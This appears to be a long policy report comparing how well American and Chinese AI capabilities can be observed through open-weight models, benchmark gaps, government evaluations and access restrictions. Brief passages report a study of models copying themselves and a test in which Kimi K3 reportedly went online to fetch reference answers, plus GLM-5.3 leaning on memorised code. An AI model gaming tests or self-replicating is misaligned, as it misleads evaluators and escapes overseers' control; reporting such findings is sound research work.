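How much an American laboratory can learn about China's abilities from a downloaded model depends on how much better China's closed models are, and the same applies to Chinese laboratories studying American models. Published test scores can be used to estimate how close each country's downloadable models come to its best known ones. On the available figures, the best downloadable American model was about level with the country's best known model in July 2024, but well behind it two years later.

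### Points and months

A single test covers only a few skills, and the best models soon answer nearly all of it correctly. Indexes therefore combine many tests into one score. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index uses a different scale, so points on the two indexes are not directly comparable.

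A gap in points is the best closed model's score minus the best open model's score on the same day. A gap in months is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model matching it. For example, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, with 51 points on the Artificial Analysis index. The best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had 60, and the 3.4 months don't predict when an open model will reach that score. When a closed developer makes a large advance, the gap in points grows immediately, but the gap in months grows only as time passes without an open model catching up.

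The useful figure for observability is the national gap, which is the score of a country's best publicly known model minus the score of its best downloadable one. If the gap is zero, foreigners can run the best model the country has shown in public. The gap excludes models that nobody has scored, whether secret or merely untested.

### The American gap

In July 2023 the best downloadable American model was about 13 points behind the country's best model on Epoch AI's index. Meta's Llama 2-70B scored 113.1, and GPT-4, which Epoch AI says led the index for roughly a year, scored 126.0. A year later Llama 3.1-405B scored 129.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best closed models, scored 130.0, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. By then, anyone in China with enough hardware could run a model about as good as those American companies sold.

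This lasted less than two months. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and by December its o1 had 142.8 points. Llama 3.1-405B was still Meta's best open model, so the gap was about 14 points. In August 2025 gpt-oss-120b, with 140.8 points, reduced the gap to less than seven for two days, until GPT-5 came out and increased it to nine. At the end of May 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4 points, about 19 more than gpt-oss-120b. The actual American gap was probably somewhat smaller, because Epoch AI had no score for Google's Gemma 4 31B, which does better than gpt-oss-120b on the Artificial Analysis index.

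The same scores give a rough estimate of the gap in months. American companies passed the level of gpt-oss-120b with o1 in December 2024, so a Chinese laboratory running gpt-oss-120b in May 2026 was seeing American ability from about 17 months earlier. Epoch's range for the model's score is wide, from 135.3 to 148.0, so that ability could have been anywhere from about ten to twenty months old.

The American gap was narrowest in mid-2024, so a comparison that starts there makes the change look steadier than it was. The gap was already wide in 2023, though not as wide as in 2026. It widened again while Meta was still giving away its best model, because OpenAI and others improved faster than Meta did. Meta's decision to close its flagship, Muse Spark, mattered later. Muse Spark had 155.1 points in Epoch's May table, so if Meta had published the model's weights in April, the gap would have been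 about four points instead of up to 19.

### The Chinese gap

China's highest-scoring model in May 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points, and its weights were public. A preview version of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2. There was therefore no gap between China's top score and its top score for a downloadable model. In January 2025, the open DeepSeek-R1 was more than six points ahead of the closed Qwen2.5-Max, and that September an open Qwen3 model was about a point ahead of the closed Qwen3-Max.

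The Chinese figure for mid-2024 is uncertain because Epoch AI has no score for Yi-Large, the flagship that 01.AI had just decided to keep closed. By September 2024, China had a downloadable model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, that scored 129.4 points, level with Meta's largest Llama, but the index doesn't show whether a closed Chinese model was better.

If one of ByteDance's closed models is stronger than Moonshot's best but has no score, the Chinese gap is larger than it appears throughout this section.

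### The same sum on a second index

The Artificial Analysis scores from July 2026 give a similar American result. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) gave Inkling 41 points on 15 July. Two days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 60, so the American gap was 19 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was third with 57, but nobody could download it until 27 July. Until then, the best downloadable Chinese model was GLM-5.2 with 51, so the Chinese gap was six points for eleven days and then closed. A similar temporary gap may open each time Moonshot sells a model for a week or two before publishing it.

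As with the two Inkling models, only scores from the same version of the index can be compared. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66 on 1 September. Within days it introduced version 4.3 of the index, with harder tests, and the model's score fell to 53. Kimi K3's score fell from 57 in July to 44. The gap between the two models on version 4.3 is nine points, but subtracting K3's new score from Fable's old one would give 22.

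The September figures give only a range for the Chinese gap and a minimum for the American one. On version 4.3, Artificial Analysis listed six American models at the top, with scores from 53 down to 47. An archived company post from The Code gives the leading open models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, 44 points each. A closed Chinese model could therefore have scored at most 47, so the Chinese gap was between zero and three points. The next three open models were also Chinese, and the last of them, an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 36. The best American open model scored no higher than that, so the American gap was at least 17 points.

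| Date | Index | American best, best open and gap | Chinese best, best open and gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Epoch | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130, Llama 3.1-405B 129: gap 1 | No score for the closed Yi-Large: gap unknown | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | Epoch | GPT-5.5 Pro 159, gpt-oss-120b 141: gap up to 19 | Kimi K2.6 152, open: gap 0 | Epoch AI |
| Mid-July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5 60, Inkling 41: gap 19 | Kimi K3 57, GLM-5.2 51: gap 6, then 0 from 27 July | Artificial Analysis; yaroslavvb |
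| September 2026 | Artificial Analysis, version 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra 53, best open at most 36: gap at least 17 | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 44, both open: gap 0 to 3 | Artificial Analysis; The Code |

These figures predate Muse Spark Open, which probably reduced the American gap considerably. Its predecessor, Muse Spark 1.1, scored 51 points in July, ten more than Inkling. If Muse Spark Open, which Meta published in October, is at least as good, Chinese laboratories can now run an American model much closer to the frontier than anything available to them in the summer. Meta gave the downloadable version extra safety training, which may have changed its score, so measuring the gap accurately requires testing that version.

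Press figures for November, credited to Artificial Analysis, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 points and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max at 43. If they are right, there is still no gap between China's best downloadable model and its best overall, even though Alibaba closed its new flagship, because Moonshot's open model is stronger. The same figures put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. Its 19-point lead over Moonshot's model is twice the September difference between the two countries' leaders. Either Anthropic made a very large advance in two months or the numbers come from different versions of the index. Until that is clear, the 65 is not a reliable basis for measuring the American gap.

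### How many months open models are behind

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open model and found the latest date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. To judge significance, it randomly resampled the test results many times and recalculated every model's score each time. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5 per cent of these samples.

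This rule favours open models. If the open model's central score has to be higher than the closed one's, the average lag is six months. Under that stricter rule, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was already five months behind on the day it was released, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed its score on 18 November 2025. The average gap in score was eight points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of seven to eleven. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about seven points, too close to the new one to show a clear trend.

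Epoch gives two reasons why the real gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, possibly because open developers work harder to improve their results on public tests. The index also leaves out models with too few public results, and closed developers do not always release their strongest models.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's testers at UK AISI, studied cybersecurity in more depth. The testers gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, including finding software flaws, breaking into websites and cryptography. Eight of the tasks would normally need someone with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro about as well as a closed model released five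 months before it.

AISI also tested the models on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these attacks takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best cyber models even when new. AISI's headline range of a four to seven month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 well but understates how far V4-Pro is behind on long attacks.

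In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in its internal tests, so open models seemed to be catching up. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks. The networks also have no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, which may have lowered their scores slightly, and it ran them through companies other than their developers. It did not claim that the smaller lag would last, since two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large advances in April.

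By October the lag was at the long end of that range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch's cyber index, where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Epoch and the institute use different tests, so this doesn't prove that open models fell further behind, but we would expect this result if they had not yet matched the April advances. Open models were also about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, so a general lag of four months can hide longer lags in particular subjects. Later cyber comparisons will have another problem, because Moonshot and Tencent now deliberately weaken their models' cyber abilities before publishing them.

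### Nationality and openness

All these lags compare the world's best open model with its best closed one, which in practice means comparing a Chinese model with an American one. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), from the end of April, the three leading open models came from Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, and the three leading closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The lag might exist because companies that publish weights hold something back, or because Chinese companies have fewer chips or less experience, but the lag alone doesn't show which.

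Epoch's May table records each model's country as well as its form of release, so it is possible to compare the four groups:

| | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | gpt-oss-120b, 140.8 |
| China | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview), 150.2 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 |

China's open models scored slightly higher than its closed ones, which suggests that publishing weights did not force a company to settle for a weaker model. The United States led by nine points among closed models, and China led by eleven among open ones. The worldwide gap between closed and open models, about eight points in May, was therefore the difference between the best American model, which was closed, and the best Chinese model, which was open. American companies published models far weaker than their best, while the leading Chinese company published its strongest, as far as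 outsiders could tell.

Each group in the table depends on one company's best model, so a single release can change the comparison. If Meta had opened Muse Spark, the world's best open model would have been American. The table also can't show what developers in either country withhold.

The worldwide lag is useful to people who defend computer networks. They want to know when criminals will be able to download a model with the abilities of today's best closed ones, and the model's nationality hardly matters to them. A government that wants to know what its rival can build needs the national gap. Chinese researchers could learn little about the limits of American ability from the American open models of May 2026, because they could already download several better Chinese models.

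### Estimates of training compute

Open weights also help outsiders estimate how much computing power went into training a model. The rule of thumb is to multiply the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters, which anyone can work out from its files, and Moonshot reported 15.5 trillion training tokens, which gives about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI lists the same figure and marks it "confident", its highest grade. The weights do not reveal the number of tokens, so even a good estimate depends partly on what the developer reports.

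Estimates of the computation used to train closed models often rely on a guess for one of the inputs. Zhipu said it had trained its closed GLM-4 models on ten trillion tokens, but Epoch AI found no parameter count for the June 2024 version and used someone else's speculative figure of 200 billion. This gives an estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the model was actually half that size, the estimate is twice the true figure.

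The largest estimates for Chinese models in Epoch's May list tend to have this weakness. Epoch estimates 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations for Qwen3-Max, a closed model, and grades that estimate "speculative". Its estimate for the open DeepSeek V4-Pro is 9.7 × 10²⁴, with the better grade "likely". American figures go much higher. The estimate for xAI's Grok 3 is about 3.5 × 10²⁶, more than twenty times that for Qwen3-Max. Epoch gives no estimate for GPT-5.5 or the newer Claude Opus models. These figures all predate Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen3.8 model, so China's maximum may have risen since.

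Outsiders can therefore estimate the computation used to train a leading Chinese model better than they can for a leading American one. But training computation is a poor guide to ability. DeepSeek-V3, released five months after Llama 3.1-405B, took less than a tenth as many operations to train and scored four points higher on Epoch's index. Outsiders also learn little from these estimates about how much computing power a company has left for its next model.

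### Download counts

Download counts are an even worse measure of what a rival can see. Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, which is good evidence that many people build on them, but a foreign laboratory needs only one copy of a model to test it thoroughly. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which few people can run, reveals far more about the limits of Chinese ability than the small models that attract many users. The counts are also unreliable, since automated systems may fetch the same file repeatedly and a company may download a model once and share it among thousands of employees. Wide use can help observers indirectly, because more users find more faults and some publish them, but no amount of use of a small Qwen model shows how good Qwen4-Max is.

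## What each side learned by running the other's models

DeepSeek's own test results put its V4 Pro model level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI, the US government's testing body, ran the weights on its own cloud servers in April 2026 and concluded that the model was about eight months behind. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission, and DeepSeek couldn't see what CAISI asked the model. Chinese researchers have been able to do the same with American models since the first Llama weights spread in 2023. But after 2024, the American models they could download were well behind those kept closed.

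### CAISI's tests, 2025–2026

CAISI published its first comparison on 30 September 2025. It ran three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4) through 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others built by CAISI with universities and federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model, on almost every test. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. The DeepSeek models also had much weaker safeguards and repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

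In December CAISI reported on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, and found it only a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi solved 56.2 per cent of the tasks on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software projects, against 54.8 for V3.1 and 63.0 for GPT-5. CAISI also asked it politically sensitive questions in four languages. Its answers matched about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the censorship.

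In its later reports, CAISI also estimates a lag in months, using item response theory, a method from school examinations, with models as the pupils and tasks as the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fits these values to all the results at once and puts the abilities on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

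On that scale, CAISI (2026) gave 800 points to V4 Pro, 999 to Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,260 to GPT-5.5. With a 460-point lead over V4 Pro, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro was closest in ability to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

| Chinese model (date of report) | How the testers ran it | American models compared | Estimated lag | Source |
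|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | Not stated in the online summary | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | None in months | CAISI |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | Not stated in the online summary | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | None in months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Weights, on CAISI's cloud servers | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months | CAISI |
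| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Weights, on CAISI's cloud servers | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Hosted model, before the weights were public | Leading American cyber models | None in months | UK AISI and CAISI |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of how evaluators got access to the models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and did not use Z.ai's API or any other company's hosted version. It used the American models through cloud APIs, in versions without the companies' outer safety filters, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The public can't get those versions.

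Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in ability. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5.2, which was six months old when GLM-5.2 came out. The two publicly available American models in the comparison did much better on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent, compared with 60.7 for Opus 4.8 and 78.0 for GPT-5.5. On GPQA, a public set of science questions, GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8. PortBench is only useful while developers haven't seen its questions. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's weights instead of using Z.ai's API, which would have put the questions on the company's machines.

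The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together and published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after its launch and before Moonshot had released the weights. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but significantly worse than the strongest American models. The institutes could test K3 early by querying it, but the way it was hosted limited them to a few cyber evaluations. Their overall cyber estimate for K3 depends on one benchmark of 41 tasks, so it is much less certain than their estimates for other models.

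Open weights also let several organisations check the same model, as happened with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's own tests and cited an assessment that CAISI had published on 17 September. Both found strong cyber abilities. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for limiting access to such models, so its results alone would carry less weight. Japan's AI Safety Institute published a separate test on 30 October. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the test found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as the previous model at writing attack code.

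A fourth evaluation, by the security company Irregular, made the high scores harder to interpret. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in one of Irregular's tests, code the model had memorised contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Memorised code can still help an attacker, but success that relies on it is weaker evidence that the model could attack software it has never seen.

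### Objections to CAISI's methods

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, announced CAISI's first DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Eric Hartford, a developer known for open models with their refusals removed, argued in an October 2025 essay, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, that CAISI had found no hidden code or stolen data in the models and had presented the ordinary weaknesses of lightly safeguarded software as a national threat.

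The scores were more mixed than Lutnick's summary. "Trailing far behind" fairly describes V3.1 against GPT-5 in cybersecurity. But across the eight tests for which CAISI later published a full table, V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three. It beat gpt-oss, the only American model in the comparison that people could download, on six.

The eight-month estimate for V4 Pro has a different weakness, because it reduces uneven results to a single number. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests. It was far behind on three others: 44 per cent against 60 on PortBench, 32 against 46 on a set of hard hacking exercises, and 46 against 63 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. CAISI gives its five subject areas equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 is the only test it reported for abstract reasoning, so that one test has a large influence on the result. CAISI also estimated the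 hacking score from only some of the exercises. Its statistical method assumes that a more able model has better odds on every task, which doesn't fit V4 Pro, since it was ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics and well behind in programming.

CAISI anticipated part of this criticism. It chose its tests before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which scores to publish. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the poor results elsewhere. Two of the three tests on which V4 Pro did badly use private questions, which makes them the hardest to prepare for. But outsiders can't check one of those two, PortBench, because its questions are private, and in May CAISI had not yet published a detailed description of it.

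The eight-month estimate is therefore more convincing for long programming tasks than for science or mathematics. It does not contradict the UK institute's five-month estimate for the same model on short hacking tasks, or Epoch AI's four-month estimate for open models in general, because they measure different things.

CAISI also changed its conclusion about cost as the models changed. In 2025 it found that an American model did the same work as V3.1 for 35 per cent less on average. In 2026 it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. The second finding makes it harder to argue that CAISI publishes only findings that favour American companies.

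### What Chinese developers took from Llama

Chinese developers mostly used American weights to build things. In 2023 they had good reason to modify the first Llama, which handled Chinese badly. Its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens included few Chinese characters, so it split many characters into several tokens. In April 2023, Cui, Yang and Yao, researchers linked to the speech-recognition company iFLYTEK, added 20,000 Chinese tokens and trained the model further on Chinese text. They needed the weights to do this, and they learned which parts of an American model carried over to another language.

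Other developers trained their own weights and borrowed only Llama's design, which they could have taken from Meta's paper and published code. 01.AI's Yi followed Llama's structure, and Baichuan, a start-up founded by the creator of the search engine Sogou, said its first model did too. Alibaba's cloud division offered Llama 2 to Chinese customers within days of its release in July 2023, while Alibaba prepared to release its own model, Qwen. By January 2025 Llama had become weaker than DeepSeek's R1, and DeepSeek was using Llama models mainly as bases to train on R1's reasoning.

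The best-known military case became public in November 2024, when Reuters reported on a paper from that June by six Chinese researchers, some of them at the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's main research body. They had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. They claimed that it beat models about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but didn't explain how they measured this. Meta pointed out that the training set, about 100,000 military dialogues, was tiny by industry standards.

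ChatBIT shows that researchers linked to the Chinese military could obtain and alter an American model. It does not show that the army used the result in operations, or that the model gave it an important new ability. Meta's licence forbade military use, but the company could not monitor or stop people who ran the model on their own computers.

### Chinese tests of American models

By November 2026 a Chinese laboratory with enough hardware could run Meta's published Llama models, Google's Gemma, two generations of xAI's Grok, Nvidia's Nemotron, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Thinking Machines' Inkling and Meta's Muse Spark Open. It could at most query the main GPT, Claude and Gemini models and Meta's Muse Wonder, whose developers decide who may use them. It could use Mythos Preview only with Anthropic's approval.

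Open weights let Chinese researchers investigate a possible danger in an American model without asking Meta, its developer. In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai asked whether Meta's Llama 3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B could set up working copies of themselves. The experiment required access to the weights, which a model on OpenAI's servers does not have. Llama succeeded in half of the trials and Qwen in 90 per cent. The researchers had supplied software that let each model operate a computer holding its files, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a model could escape from a well-guarded server.

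The broader Chinese studies also cover closed American models. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published an assessment of seven kinds of severe risk, including cyberattack, biological weapons and deception. It tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google along with Chinese ones, and found that none crossed its "red lines", the levels it considered intolerable. The laboratory had written the framework for the assessment with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. That November Concordia AI began publishing regular comparisons of about 50 models from 15 companies in China, the United States and Europe, based on existing benchmarks.

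These studies let Chinese readers compare the two countries' models on the same tests, which is useful even without access to the weights. But a closed model might score poorly on a dangerous task because it refused, rather than because it lacked the ability. CAISI avoided much of this problem with American closed models because the developers gave it versions with fewer safeguards. No Chinese institute has reported having such access.

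Much official Chinese testing has looked at Chinese models. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT, a government research institute for telecommunications and computing, released results from tests of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. It rated nine as medium risk but did not name the models behind most of the reported results. Such results show foreign readers the general state of Chinese models but not which model has which weakness. Those readers would learn more by downloading the models and testing them.

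Published tests also give an uneven picture of what each side knows. CAISI has instructions to publish evaluations of Chinese models, while a Chinese company that studies gpt-oss closely has little reason to announce what it found. So the shortage of Chinese reports is only weak evidence that Chinese engineers have learned little.

### What fine-tuning can measure

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss shows how much more someone with a model's weights can learn about it than an ordinary user can. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous the model could become if a skilled group tried to misuse it. Before the release, they fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They then compared the fine-tuned versions with o3, one of OpenAI's closed reasoning models, and with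 open models, including Chinese ones.

The altered gpt-oss did worse in both fields than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, the altered model may have been slightly more capable than existing open models, but it was not substantially better. OpenAI used these results in deciding to publish the weights.

An ordinary user of gpt-oss would have met refusals and learned little about either subject. OpenAI could estimate what the model might do after a determined effort to improve it, which is the more relevant measure because the release can't be reversed. The estimate still depends on how good that effort was. OpenAI had its own training software and experienced staff, but also an interest in finding the model safe enough to release. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power, including a laboratory in China, can now repeat the study,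 whereas outsiders would need OpenAI's cooperation to do the same with GPT-5.

CAISI's published tests of Chinese models have not gone as far. It tested GLM-5.2 with the model's built-in refusals intact and did not test versions that others had altered to remove them. CAISI acknowledges that anyone who runs the model can get around its safeguards, and describes its misuse results as a lower bound. The scores are for GLM-5.2 roughly as Z.ai released it, so they do not show how much more capable a specialist could make it by fine-tuning.

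### The case that China became the more observable country

In early 2023 Chinese researchers could study Llama's weights, while few large Chinese models were available to anyone. By the summer of 2026 American researchers could download the best models China had shown publicly, or ones nearly as good, while the American models that Chinese researchers could download were far behind Claude and GPT.

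CAISI could check DeepSeek's claims against its own results, keep its questions secret, repeat tests as often as it liked and compare the results with those of American closed models with their filters off. A Chinese institute making the same comparison could run the Chinese models, but it would have to test the American ones through accounts that the developers could close, with filters it could not remove. American and allied governments therefore have better measurements of both countries' public models, and so a better idea of the gap between them.

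The argument holds even if CAISI's estimates are inexact. CAISI's critics can download V4 Pro, run the public tests themselves, and change any settings they think CAISI chose poorly. Hardly any outsider can check Anthropic's or OpenAI's claims about their best models this way. Access to working models gives the most direct evidence of ability, and by that measure China did become easier to observe between 2023 and mid-2026. Muse Spark Open has weakened the case since October.

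### What a downloaded model leaves out

The testing institutes work quickly but start late. CAISI's first DeepSeek report covered R1 eight months after the model's release, and DeepSeek published a newer experimental model the day before the report appeared. CAISI needed only about three weeks for GLM-5.2, but it can't make up for the months in which a developer has a finished model to itself. American companies often let it test models before release. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists tests by the British and American institutes on OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in late 2024. There is no public record of a Chinese company giving the institutes the same opportunity.

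A test can also miss abilities that a model has. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower until CAISI used a short prompt, published by Z.ai, that asked the model to format its answer in a particular way. UK AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use during a test changes how capable the agent appears and how fast the best models seem to be improving. Such problems usually make a foreign model look weaker than it is, because its developer knows best how to run it.

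Cheating has the opposite effect. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reported that during a test by the American firm Frontier Security, K3 went online, found the reference solutions and used them as its answers. Ding and Anderson wrote that this happened in one of the UK institute's testing environments, but according to Business Standard only the benchmark software came from the institute. Testers can spot this behaviour by checking the full record of a run, but a reader who sees only the final score can't.

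Cyber tests have been further limited since Moonshot and Tencent began filtering material about attacks out of their training data. UK AISI reported in October that such filtering was effective in open-weight protein models, but that fine-tuning might undo its effect. If language models behave the same way, a foreign tester might recover some of the missing ability by fine-tuning.

Researchers can learn even less from weights about how a company made its model. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on Nvidia chips that American rules bar from China, and of distilling American models on a large scale. Moonshot had not responded by the time Business Standard published its report. Anyone could download K3 and look for similarities between its answers and those of Claude or GPT, but these can also come from training on the AI-written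 text that now fills much of the internet. The type of chip leaves no reliable trace in the weights. Purchase records, training logs or witness accounts would be better evidence, but they don't come with the download.

A foreign tester also cannot learn from the weights who uses a model, or whether an army or intelligence service has a better version. Reuters found out about ChatBIT because its makers published a paper. Meta could not have discovered it by examining Llama, just as CAISI cannot learn how the Chinese military uses DeepSeek V4 Pro by testing a copy of the model.

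## Who may query the other country's closed models

An American can open an Alibaba account and query the company's closed flagship, Qwen4-Max, for a few dollars, but a researcher in Beijing who opens a Claude account breaks Anthropic's terms. American companies have tightened such restrictions since 2024 and accuse Chinese developers of evading them on a huge scale. Most of the restrictions are terms of service rather than laws, so the usual penalty for breaking them is a closed account.

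### From blocked traffic to barred owners

OpenAI never listed China among the countries it serves, but at first it did little to keep Chinese developers off its API. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* notes that the company appeared to be serving API customers in countries it did not officially support. *OpenAI's closed door boost to local LLM developers* reports that quite a few start-ups in mainland China had built models or applications on the API (Zhang, 2024). On 24 June 2024 OpenAI warned these customers that it would block their traffic from 9 July. Yicai Global reported that OpenAI's list of 188 supported places did not include mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao.

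The block enforced an existing policy, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) pointed out. Many Chinese developers were already using virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Microsoft, which also sold OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, said at the time that its offer to eligible Chinese customers had not changed. The block therefore made testing OpenAI's models from China harder and less reliable, but not impossible. Shanghai AI Laboratory still included models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the risk assessment it published a year later. It could have reached them in several ways, including through a foreign partner.

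In September 2025, Anthropic barred any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it does not serve, wherever the organisation operates (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). Its terms already excluded users in China, but Chinese companies had kept using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these companies could use Claude to train competing models. A commentator quoted by the Daily Tribune (2025) called the rule the first formal, public ban of this kind by a major American AI company.

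After that, a Chinese developer's office in Singapore could no longer test Claude openly. The terms depend on location and ownership, not nationality, so a Chinese academic at a British university can still use it.

### The export order of June 2026

For less than three weeks, access also depended on nationality. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person used its Mythos and Fable models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States". It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

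Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction on 26 June and withdrew the whole order a few days later. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying that neither family of models needed an export licence any longer. DW reported that Fable 5 would return "globally" the next day, but that included only the countries Anthropic serves, so Chinese users remained excluded.

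The order's legal basis was new. The department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology moves abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order treated use of a model through an API as an export anyway, although Congress was still considering a bill to give the department that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. China's draft controls follow the older American position and do not restrict API access. Since Lutnick withdrew the order, company terms have again been the main barrier for Chinese users of Claude, but his department has shown that it is willing to impose its own restrictions.

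### Models for selected organisations

Mythos Preview is still open only to organisations that Anthropic selects. Anthropic says on its website that it is extending access to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Many foreigners can therefore use the model, but Anthropic's terms bar all Chinese organisations.

At least one Chinese institution has asked for access to a closed American model. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relays a New York Times report, describes a closed-door meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access to Mythos, and they refused. American officials believed that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. If they were right, the Chinese government either had no access to Mythos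 and wanted it, or had unlawful access and wanted lawful access.

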